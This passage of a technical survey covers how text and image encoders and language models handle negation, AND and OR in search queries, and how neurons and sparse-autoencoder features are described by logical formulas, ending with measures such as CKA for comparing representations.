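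CLIP makes the same error. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on COCO, a collection of photos with labelled objects. Given the query "a X", for a typical object X, CLIP ranks a photo with X above a photo without it 88 per cent of the time. The query "no X" should reverse this order, but CLIP ranks the photo without X higher only 11 per cent of the time, so "no X" finds photos with X about as well as "a X" does.

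In text search, *LogiCoL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a query of the form "A and B", such as "films set in Libya and Tunisia", with the query "A but not B". No film can answer both, but the two queries' similarity scores for their top documents correlated at 0.88. *NSFL* cites this number as a general property of encoders, although it comes from a single example. A second example, with three concepts, gave 0.64.

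*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) tests the problem more broadly, with 3,357 queries that combine Wikipedia categories using AND, OR and NOT. Crowdworkers checked that the queries sounded natural, and the correct answer to each is a set of Wikipedia entities. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search methods on QUEST. The best ones found 42 per cent of the correct entities in their top 100 results, compared with 20 per cent for BM25, a standard method that matches words.

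Orion Weller, Dawn Lawrie and Benjamin Van Durme published NevIR in 2024 to test negation alone. Each item has two queries that differ only by a negation and two documents, one for each query. An encoder gets the item right if it ranks the correct document first for both queries. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of items right. An encoder unaffected by negation would get every item wrong, because it would rank the same document first for both queries. According to *NSFL*, BGE-Large gets 25.6 per cent right and E5 gets 19.1 per cent.

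### Whether "not" is noise or an unused signal

These failures may mean that encoders treat "not" as little more than noise. *NSFL* takes this view and tests it on QUEST queries of the form "A but not B". It measures how a document's score for A alone changes when "and B" or "but not B" is added to the query. If the encoder handled negation correctly, the two changes would usually have opposite signs. They had the same sign for 69 to 78 per cent of documents, depending on the encoder, and were typically about equally large. *NSFL* had predicted that "not" would at least weaken the change, but withdrew this prediction after the test.

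Alshehri and colleagues argue that CLIP encodes negation but similarity scoring fails to use it. They subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" for many objects. The differences were about 31 per cent as long as a full embedding and pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. When they ranked photos by the dot product with this difference alone, a photo without X came above a photo with X 70 per cent of the time.

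To see why this signal doesn't affect the ranking, they split each query's vector into two perpendicular parts. The first part lies in the span of the vectors for the concepts in the query, so its dot product with a photo is a weighted sum of the photo's concept scores. Anything specific to the operator must come from the second part, the remainder. For "not A", the remainder alone ranks photos correctly 68 per cent of the time, but the first part outweighs it. Multiplying the remainder by increasing factors raised the accuracy of the whole query from 12 to about 66 per cent.

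The same treatment fails for "neither A nor B", which is the negation of an OR by De Morgan's laws. Here the remainder ranks photos correctly only 17 per cent of the time, because it ranks photos higher when the two objects are prominent. Rewording the query as "not A and not B" makes almost no difference.

These findings are compatible because one set concerns the total score and the other concerns a component of it. The signal in that component is real, because its direction recurs across dozens of objects, but it is weak. Even after amplification it reaches only 66 per cent accuracy, whereas scoring photos for X and reversing the order gives 89 per cent. The signal also depends on the wording, since the remainder ranks photos correctly 65 per cent of the time for "not a X" but only 53 per cent for "no X", which is hardly better than chance. When Alshehri and colleagues swapped the remainders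 of different objects, accuracy fell to 51 per cent. The part of "not" that all objects share therefore can't determine which photos to exclude.

### Training an encoder with logical losses

Fine-tuning CLIP on captions with negation barely helps with "no X". Five fine-tuned versions ranked the photo without X above the one with X only 9 to 19 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues' method, LogiCoL, instead trains text encoders on relations between queries. It puts queries that share concepts but use different operators in the same training batch, and adds two penalties to the usual contrastive loss.

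The first applies to queries that can't share an answer, such as "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" and "orchids of Thailand". The method converts each query's similarity scores for the documents in the batch into probabilities that add up to 1. If D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, the penalty is

max(γ₁ − D, 0),

so it disappears once the difference reaches the margin γ₁.

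The second penalty applies when every answer to a query q₁ also answers a query q₂, as with "A and B" and "A", or "A" and "A or B". For each document d, it is

max(ln s(q₁, d) − ln s(q₂, d) + γ₂, 0),

where s is the similarity score. A document that scores high on the narrower query but low on the broader one increases the loss.

Shen and colleagues tested four encoders on a larger version of QUEST. Training with LogiCoL instead of ordinary contrastive training increased the share of correct documents in the top 100 by 1 to 5 percentage points for AND and by 2 to 5 points for NOT. For OR, the share rose by 0.7 points with one encoder and fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points with the other three.

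The penalties account for little of the improvement. On the original QUEST queries, the new training queries and batches alone raised E5 from 40.0 to 41.7 per cent, and adding the penalties raised it to 42.1. The training doesn't carry over well to other tests. On NevIR, the LogiCoL version of E5 gets 11.7 per cent right, compared with 19.1 per cent for the original.

### Rescoring without training

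*NSFL* leaves the encoder as it is and changes only the scores:

1. Encode the full query Q, each concept separately, and a joint phrase such as "A that are also B".
2. Retrieve the 1,000 documents with the highest similarity to Q.
3. Compute each document's similarity to all of these vectors, and combine the results with the rule for the query's operator.
4. Return the 100 documents with the highest new scores.

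In the rules below, s(AB) is a document's score for the joint phrase.

| Query | New score | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2s(Q) − max(s(A), s(B)) | s(Q), if s(Q) is above s(A) + s(B) |
| A but not B | s(A) − g(s(AB) − s(A)) | s(AB), if it is below both s(A) and s(B) |
| A or B | max(s(A), s(B), s(AB), s(Q)) | min(s(AB), s(Q)), if s(AB) is below both s(A) and s(B) |

The rule for NOT measures how much adding B changes the score and applies the opposite change. The weight g is s(B) divided by the highest s(B) among the retrieved documents, so the correction is strongest for documents that match B well. The rule for OR is the fuzzy max with two extra scores. It includes the joint phrase because a document that satisfies both concepts also satisfies the OR.

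With g = 1, and assuming that the full OR query doesn't score higher than its parts, BLIP's scores for the dog pictures become:

| Second concept | "dog and …" | "dog but not …" | "dog or …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| giraffe (absent) | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| man (present) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

The AND and NOT queries now score high where they are true and low where they are false.

The exception to the OR rule is meant to lower the scores of documents that match neither concept, but it can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose a document scores 0.36 for A, 0.32 for B, 0.30 for the joint phrase and 0.31 for the full query. The joint score is below both concept scores, so the document gets 0.30. A second document scores 0.33, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.28 on the same four measures. Its joint score is above its score for B, so the exception doesn't apply and it gets 0.33. It ranks higher than the first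 document although it is worse on all four scores. The paper acknowledges that the exception breaks monotonicity, the requirement that better inputs never lower the result.

On QUEST, the method improved mean average precision by 19 to 22 per cent on average for four text encoders. The improvement was 1 to 16 per cent for two-way ORs and 12 to 37 per cent for three-way ORs. For BGE-Large, the two-way improvement was not statistically significant. Absolute scores stayed low. BGE-Large rose from 0.065 to 0.079, where 1 is perfect. Combining the separate concept scores with plain max and min gave 0.056, lower than encoding the query as written, but the paper doesn't report this comparison for OR alone.

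The new rule isn't always the best choice for NOT either. With BLIP on COCO images, it scored 0.514 on "A but not B", while orthogonal negation, which removes the unwanted concept's direction from the query, scored 0.639.

The largest improvement was on NevIR, where BGE-Large went from 25.6 to 50.8 per cent. The rule scores a document as 2s(q₂) − s(q₁), where q₂ is the negated query and q₁ is the same query without the negation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the first document's score minus the second's on q₁ and q₂ respectively. Normally p₂ has to be negative for the encoder to get q₂ right. Under the new rule, 2p₂ − p₁ has to be negative, so the negation only has to cut the encoder's preference for the first document by more than half. The result supports the view that encoders contain a usable negation signal, at least when the query without "not" is also available.

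*NSFL* describes its operators as engineering solutions rather than a logical system. Their outputs can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and AND over three concepts needs its own formula because applying the two-concept rule twice works worse. The method therefore covers a fixed list of query types and can't handle arbitrary nested formulas. AND remains its weakest operator. *NSFL* also warns that excluding a concept may suppress results about a group of people correlated with it.

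Rescoring 1,000 documents may be too slow for some systems, so the paper also describes a search for a single query vector that maximises each rule. This improved the NOT results but left the OR results unchanged, probably because the search starts from the vector of the full query. The OR rule takes the maximum of several similarities, and this vector's similarity to itself is already 1, so no other vector can score higher.

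### "Not" inside language models

A language model that reads the query and the document together can do much better. Degenhart and colleagues had GPT-Oss-120B rate documents for queries about invented people's preferences, such as who likes one thing but not another. Its top five results scored 0.97 out of 1 for ranking quality. The task was fairly easy, because the candidates included all the correct documents and only ten others.

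*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how smaller models handle negation internally. It compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect next word after prompts of the form "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six models gave the correct word the higher probability for only 45 to 58 per cent of these prompts, compared with 92 to 97 per cent for the versions without "not". But adding "not" shifted the odds in the right direction in at least 95 per cent of cases. As on NevIR, the models respond to negation more often than their answers suggest.

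Part of the problem comes from attention in the later layers, which favours words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Blocking this attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. The best place to start blocking was chosen using the same prompts, so the improvement on new prompts might be smaller.

Zhou and colleagues trace the processing of negation through Llama-3.1-8B in three steps:

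1. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word. By layer 4, a linear classifier at that position can tell almost perfectly whether the word is negated.
2. Around layer 14, attention carries a representation of the whole phrase, such as "not in Asia", to the last token.
3. Later feed-forward layers turn this representation into possible answers.

The model could find an answer by suppressing words related to the negated concept, or by constructing a representation of what remains. To compare these explanations, Zhou and colleagues listed the ten words that each middle layer's attention output promoted most and the ten it suppressed most. Another language model classified promoted words as fitting the negated phrase in more than 80 per cent of examples, such as "solid" for "not gas", and suppressed words as related to the negated concept in more than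 30 per cent. The criterion is lenient for both explanations, since one suitable word in any of nine layers is enough.

For "not in Asia", the attention output promotes "America", and a later feature promotes "England", "USA" and "Paris". The model seems to produce a few typical alternatives. This is closer to an OR over likely answers than to Boolean NOT, which covers everything outside the concept.

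Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) show in *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation* that a single direction can control negation in several languages. They took the difference in means between negated and plain sentences, then added or subtracted it while a model translated new sentences. A translation counted as a success if its polarity reversed and the rest of its meaning stayed the same. Across six models and four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), a direction from English sentences successfully removed negation in 77 to 99 per cent of cases and added it in 48 to 100 per cent. Random directions typically had no effect.

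In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, a single sparse-autoencoder feature selected on English sentences reversed the polarity in 91 to 99 per cent of cases across the four languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the range was 57 to 92 per cent. The features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to select them.

Gemma's negation feature responds mainly to the negation word itself, while Llama's responds to other words in a negated context. Subtracting Gemma's feature in layer 4 may therefore be much like deleting "not" before the later layers process it. A model can also translate a negated sentence without working out what the negation excludes.

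### What is measured for "or"

Neither of these studies of language models examines "or", so the evidence on it comes mostly from encoders. Alshehri and colleagues found that replacing "and" with "or" in CLIP queries had almost no effect on the ranking of photos. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.94, about the same as for a trivial rewording (0.95) and far above that for unrelated queries (0.27).

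This does less harm than one might expect. CLIP's score for a two-concept query is close to the average of its scores for the two concepts. An average, like a sum, can serve as either OR or AND depending on the threshold, and a search engine shows a ranking without applying a threshold. Noisy scores affect AND more than OR, because a strong match on one concept can make up for the absence of the other.

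Shen and colleagues propose that ordinary contrastive training makes an encoder treat every operator as OR, and they use this to explain why LogiCoL slightly reduced performance on OR queries. The averaging account explains the same pattern without requiring the encoder to represent OR.

Benchmark scores can't easily settle the question, because OR queries usually have more correct answers, which makes it easier to find some of them by chance. On QUEST, BGE-Large has a mean average precision of 0.135 on two-way ORs, 0.038 on two-way ANDs and 0.050 on "A but not B". On the larger version of QUEST, however, E5 with ordinary training finds only 14 per cent of the correct documents for OR in its top 100, compared with 23 per cent for AND, probably because many OR queries have more than 100 correct documents.

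Degenhart and colleagues tried to test logic separately from general knowledge with LIMIT+, which adds operators to LIMIT's queries about invented people. The LogiCoL encoder found 42 per cent of the correct documents on QUEST but under 2 per cent on LIMIT+. It also found under 2 per cent for queries about a single preference, so we can learn little from the drop about how it handles operators. A comparison using SPLADE, which represents a text by weights on vocabulary words, was more informative. Encoding each part of a two-way OR query separately and combining the vectors arithmetically gave a ranking quality of 0.31, compared with 0.27 for encoding the whole query.

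The most direct test of "or" is in FACTOR-Bench, a benchmark by Alshehri and colleagues. The model sees a photo with exactly one of two objects and must choose the better description between "a car or a bicycle" and "a car and a bicycle". CLIP chose correctly 42 per cent of the time and SigLIP 2 74 per cent. Two versions of CLIP trained on extra negation data scored only 19 and 27 per cent, so training for one operator may harm another.

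Alshehri and colleagues also propose a repair, in which a language model first extracts the concepts and operators from the query. The encoder scores each concept separately, and a formula converts the score into a degree of truth p. NOT is 1 − p, and the other operators use a power mean,

((p₁^γ + p₂^γ)/2)^(1/γ),

with γ = 10 for OR, which is close to the max, and γ = −1 for AND, which leans towards the min. The method then adjusts CLIP's original score by how far the result differs from a plain average. This raised CLIP's accuracy on the OR test from 42 to 91 per cent. But "or" is the correct answer to every question in that test, so always choosing "or" would score 100 per cent. The repair favours "or" for every photo, because the power mean for OR is never lower than the one for AND.

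A test with nested queries avoids this problem because the model has to choose between captions that both contain an AND and an OR, such as "(A and B) or C" and "(A or B) and C". CLIP's own scores were correct 51 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. Applying the repair to each bracket in turn raised this to 80.5 per cent.

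## Describing neurons and features by logical formulas

A logical formula can also describe a unit already in a network, such as a neuron. The analyst records which inputs make the unit fire and looks for a combination of named concepts that covers the same inputs. For example, a neuron that fires on lakes and rivers would get the formula "lake OR river". *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this method.

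### Scoring a formula by its overlap

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network that they used to recognise scenes. Their test photos were labelled with the objects, parts and colours at each pixel, so each of 1,105 concepts is either true or false of a pixel. They also made each neuron's activations binary, setting a threshold so that the neuron counts as firing on 0.5 per cent of all pixels.

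They score a formula by its intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (items where the neuron fires and the formula is true) / (items where the neuron fires, the formula is true, or both).

The IoU is 1 if the neuron and the formula pick out exactly the same items, and 0 if they have none in common.

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 items, and the concept "water" covers 150 items, including 60 of those. The neuron and the concept together cover 190 items, so the IoU is 60/190 = 0.32. "River" covers 50 further items, and the neuron fires on 30 of them, so the formula "water OR river" raises the IoU to 90/210 = 0.43. Of the 200 items this formula covers, 40 are blue, and the neuron fires on only 5 of those. Excluding the blue items, which gives "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", raises the IoU to 85/175 = 0.49.

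| Formula | Items covered | Neuron also fires | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| water OR river | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 160 | 85 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

A formula's precision is the share of the items it covers that activate the neuron, and its recall is the share of the items activating the neuron that it covers.

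There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and again keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

Allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula joins eight places, including baseball fields and tennis courts, and excludes football fields and railings. This formula has an IoU of 0.17 and shows that the neuron responds to sports fields in general.

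Even the longer formulas fit the neurons loosely. If a formula and a neuron cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.099 means that the formula covers only 18 per cent of the neuron's pixels. The photos may lack labels for what the neuron detects, or its activity may be partly noise.

### Why a long OR can mislead

A longer formula can hardly score worse, since a search that may use ten concepts can still return one. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever

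new hits / new false alarms > current IoU,

where a hit is a newly covered item on which the neuron fires and a false alarm is one on which it doesn't. At an IoU of 0.05, one hit for every 19 false alarms is enough. This is still about ten times better than chance for a neuron that fires on 0.5 per cent of pixels, but a concept can achieve it just by appearing in the same scenes. "Grass" might do so for the sports-field neuron.

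A long OR can therefore mean that the neuron detects one broad concept, that it responds to several unrelated things, or that the search has overfitted. In the water example, suppose "umbrella" covers three more items and the neuron fires on two of them. Adding "umbrella" to the formula raises the IoU from 0.429 to 0.436, although two hits could easily be a coincidence. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from at each step, some will fit by chance. Testing the finished formula on new inputs would expose the terms that fit only by chance.

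To distinguish broad concepts from unrelated ones, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 31 per cent were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. The other 88 neurons fell into three groups:

| Type of formula | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | kinds of tower |
| Concepts that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
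| One concept without another | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |

The cradle neuron detects vertical rails, but the photos had no label for them, so its formula reads like a list of unrelated things. A reader couldn't tell this from the formula alone. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the human vocabulary. They cite Nick Cammarata's argument that neurons which seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern.

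The number of neurons classed as polysemantic also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each neuron's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. About 85 per cent of 128 neurons were polysemantic when all ranges were counted, while about 15 per cent fired for related concepts in every range. But many formulas for weak activations are uninformative, because the search defaults to concepts that are present in almost every image.

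A high IoU can be equally uninformative. Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One formula, with an IoU of 0.586, requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of most sentence pairs. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so the high score may only mean that this neuron fires often. Mu and Andreas list the neuron as "unclear".

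A neuron that closely matches a formula does not necessarily help the network predict accurately. In the image network, predictions were more accurate when neurons with high IoUs were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, they were less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), because the neurons that simple formulas described well often relied on shortcuts. For example, one neuron fired when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction".

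Precision and recall are more informative than the IoU, because adding a term with OR can lower precision but never recall. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses both to evaluate rules for features in attention layers. A rule may combine two separated tokens, as in "Vancouver … speaks", which predicts "English". It may also depend on a token's absence, which works like NOT. The paper measures how well such rules predict when a feature is active as the number of token pairs grows.

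### Finding the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops a partial formula that scores badly, even if adding one more concept would have made it the best. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives the first practical method that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. The method calculates limits on a formula's score without evaluating the formula on every pixel. For example, if two concepts cover 60 and 30 of the pixels where a neuron fires, their OR covers between 60 and 90, and exactly 90 if no pixel has both labels. The method discards a partial formula once no extension of it could beat a score that another formula is certain to reach.

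With 1,198 concepts, many of which overlap, there are about 15 billion ways to write a formula of up to three concepts. The new method calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average, compared with 53,775 for ordinary beam search. Both took about 1.6 hours per neuron. A beam search guided by the same limits took two minutes but lost the guarantee.

The table compares ordinary results with the optimal ones for three image networks. The IoUs are averages over the neurons whose formulas differed.

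| Network | Neurons with a different formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The wording of an explanation therefore changes more than its fit. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so many of the DenseNet neurons are borderline with either formula. "Optimal" also applies only to formulas that add one new concept at a time, which excludes, for example, "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".

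Some of the different formulas have exactly the same IoU, so it can't be used to choose between them. For one neuron, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal method gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, which never occurs in the photos. The first formula suggests that the neuron wouldn't activate in that case, but there is no photo to test this on.

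### Adding missing concepts

A search can use only concepts that someone has labelled. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced human labels with labels from a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match any word the user supplies. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. For the strongest range in a scene-recognition network, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with human labels. For the weakest range, human labels did slightly better, at 0.219 compared with 0.212, but the formulas for this range tend to use common concepts such as "building" or "person".

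The two sets of formulas shared 86 per cent of their concepts for the weakest activations but only 56 per cent for the strongest. Some differences are minor, such as "CD player" instead of "video player". Others come from gaps in the list of concepts. One neuron seemed to detect shop windows, but the list had no such entry, so both methods returned related concepts such as "trade name". Adding the missing words changed the formula and raised its IoU.

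The advantage was larger for a network that identifies bird species. Human labels existed only for a different set of photos, and using them produced formulas containing "pool table" and "car" for some of the bird network's neurons. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.052 with those photos and 0.077 with model-made labels on bird photos. In a study, 100 participants rated the concepts' relevance to the task at an average of 4.3 out of 5 for the new method and 1.5 for the old one. A formula with a fairly high IoU can therefore describe the test photos more than the neuron's function.

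### Rules for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers usually describe the features of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the inputs that activate them most strongly. Zhang and colleagues checked how well such descriptions fit new inputs. They placed each of 168,964 tokens from the vocabulary of the language model Gemma-2-2B after two examples of a task about first letters, and recorded the token's embedding after layer 12. They also recorded which tokens activated each feature in 36 autoencoders.

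For each feature tested, the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens that activate the feature and 30 similar tokens that don't. It then wrote a rule of at most 20 words or answered that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, it used only the rule to choose which held-out tokens fit. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating tokens that the rule accepts and the share of other tokens that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

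In a random sample of 150 features, 79 per cent got a rule, but only 26 per cent passed the test. Counting rules without testing them would therefore greatly overestimate how many features have a simple description. Some of the failures may be due to the use of isolated tokens, which can't reveal how a feature responds to a word's context.

Scores can also be misleadingly high because the held-out samples contain a fixed number of tokens from each group. A rule that accepts too many tokens makes fewer errors on these samples than it would on the whole vocabulary. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the feature that best matches the letter b also fires on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". Its rule scored 0.93 on the held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

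### Combining features with AND

The meet of two features, in the sense of formal concept analysis, is the set of tokens on which both fire. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of features that fire together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 37 of the meets (31 per cent), a rule had an F1 above 0.7 on held-out tokens. A language model then compared each meet with its two features:

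| Judgement | Meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True conjunction | 14 | names from the ancient world AND words for "outdated" gives words such as "ancient" and "fossil" |
| Partial | 16 | the meet captures only part of what the features share |
| Novel | 7 | forms of "add" AND verbs of arranging gives verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete" |

Of the 120 meets, 14 (12 per cent) are both well described and what one would expect from AND. The share is probably lower for arbitrary pairs, because these pairs were chosen for firing together. One pair had a meet with no describable pattern even though it fired together 18 times as often as chance.

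The division into three kinds is also less certain than the count of 37. The language model judged that a meet captured what its features share for 38 per cent of the well-described meets and 37 per cent of the others. A "novel" meet may also just be one whose connection the language model failed to identify. For instance, adding and arranging are both things one does to a list.

The same method failed for "A but not B". Only 1 to 4 per cent of these differences had a rule with an F1 above 0.7, and on average the rules did no better than guessing. They were more likely to accept tokens on which both features fire than the tokens they were supposed to describe. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meet usually contains the most typical tokens of both features, which leaves only peripheral ones for the difference. An OR of two features is also hard to describe, because it includes the peripheral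 tokens of both.

AND can also combine unselective features into a selective detector. With image embeddings, Zhang and colleagues looked for features that pick out photos of tench, a kind of fish. In one autoencoder, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.45, and requiring five features to fire together raised it to 0.77. But each feature of a ReLU autoencoder fires on a half-space, so features combined with AND can't cover two separate groups without also including the space between them.

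### Whether a feature is one concept or several

Formulas are built from basic units, and autoencoders of different sizes provide different ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three shapes in three colours. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because training penalises active features and a blue square then activates one feature instead of two.

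| Features learned | Formula for "blue square" | Formula for "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (colours and shapes) | blue AND square | blue |
| 9 (combinations) | blue square | blue circle OR blue square OR blue triangle |

The same concept is therefore a basic unit in one autoencoder and an AND or an OR in the other, so an operator in a formula may reflect the autoencoder's size rather than anything the network does.

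Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If the smaller autoencoder reconstructed embeddings better with the added feature, the feature had supplied information it lacked. Of 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768, and features of this kind tended to improve the reconstruction. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure". A formula built from the smaller autoencoder's features can't include these missing features, just as a formula for an image neuron can't include an unlabelled object.

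To test whether features are indivisible, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the representation vectors of 49,152 features. It rewrote each vector as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

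The decomposition accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the vectors. It also adds directions without regard to when the features fire. Adding representation vectors often corresponds to AND, but the Einstein feature may not fire every time all its parts apply.

Feature splitting also shows how an OR over features differs from a single broader feature. Zhang and colleagues took the feature for a letter in an autoencoder with about 4,000 features and looked for its fragments in one with about 65,000. They counted a feature as a fragment if at least half of its tokens were inside the original feature. With 40 features active per token, each letter typically had 579 fragments, which together covered about 75 per cent of the original. The smallest single feature that contained 90 per cent of the fragments' tokens was 11 times as large as their union, so replacing the OR of the fragments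 with that feature would include many unrelated tokens.

### Groups of neurons

Instead of training an autoencoder, one can go back to the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those of autoencoders. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use groups of neurons that are active together. They arrange the activations in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as

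A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a group of neurons with their weights, and Y gives the strength of each group on each token. Strengths cannot be negative, so groups can only add to one another. The method keeps only the largest weights in each group.

With 100 groups per layer, these features detected concepts about as well as published autoencoders and were better at steering the model's text towards a concept. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 groups, so it is unclear whether the method would find thousands of narrow concepts.

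Applying the method again to the groups it produces merges narrow concepts into broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, groups for individual days merged into groups for parts of the week and then into one for "day of the week". The groups for the seven days share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own.

Shafran and colleagues tested these neurons by amplifying them in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that". Amplifying the core raised the next-word scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases.

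The core can be described as "Monday OR Tuesday OR … OR Sunday" or as "day of the week". Because there are no other days, the two descriptions cover the same things, so we can't tell from this example whether the model combines seven concepts or has one broader concept.

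## Testing whether the map preserves the original structure

Choosing 20 concepts gives an analyst a map from embeddings of several thousand numbers to lists of 20 scores. The map may keep similar inputs close together, keep the information that the network needs, or give the right answers for "A or B". A map can do one of these without doing the others, so each needs its own test. Each test also needs a control that shows how well a meaningless map would do.

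### Comparing distances

The easiest test is to compute the distance between every pair of inputs twice, once from the embeddings and once from the concept scores, and then calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The correlation is 1 if the map keeps the order of the pairs from nearest to farthest, and −1 if it reverses that order.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances and takes their size into account. We first subtract the average embedding from every embedding and the average score list from every score list. Kᵢⱼ is then the dot product of the embeddings of inputs i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the dot product of their score lists. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables of numbers:

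CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the tables agree up to an overall scale.

Suppose the brick, dog, aeroplane and sparrow score 0 or 1 for "animal" and "flies", and their embeddings have a third coordinate for size. The brick and the sparrow have size 0, and the dog and the aeroplane have size s. The map drops the size and keeps the two scores. These are the squared distances:

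| Pairs | Embeddings, s = 0.5 | Embeddings, s = 2 | Concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| brick or sparrow with dog or aeroplane | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| brick with sparrow, dog with aeroplane | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank correlation with the scores | 1 | −1 | |
| CKA with the scores | 0.98 | 0.33 | |

When s is 2, the map reverses the order of the distances, yet the scores still give the right answer to "animal or flies" for all four inputs. A low similarity therefore means that much of the original structure concerns something other than the chosen concepts, not that the operators fail. Conversely, rotating the two scores by 45 degrees leaves all distances and CKA unchanged, but the new coordinates no longer measure "animal" and "flies".

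CKA can also be high by chance. If each embedding consisted of 4,096 independent random numbers and each score list consisted of 20 random numbers unrelated to them, CKA would be about 0.40 with 100 inputs, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 10,000. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a representation, or shuffling the inputs so that they no longer correspond, can raise standard CKA. The paper uses a debiased version, which can fall below zero.

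According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular debiased estimator can give arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when both the inputs and the neurons are small samples. This problem matters more for brain recordings than for artificial networks, where an analyst can record every neuron. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that has one.

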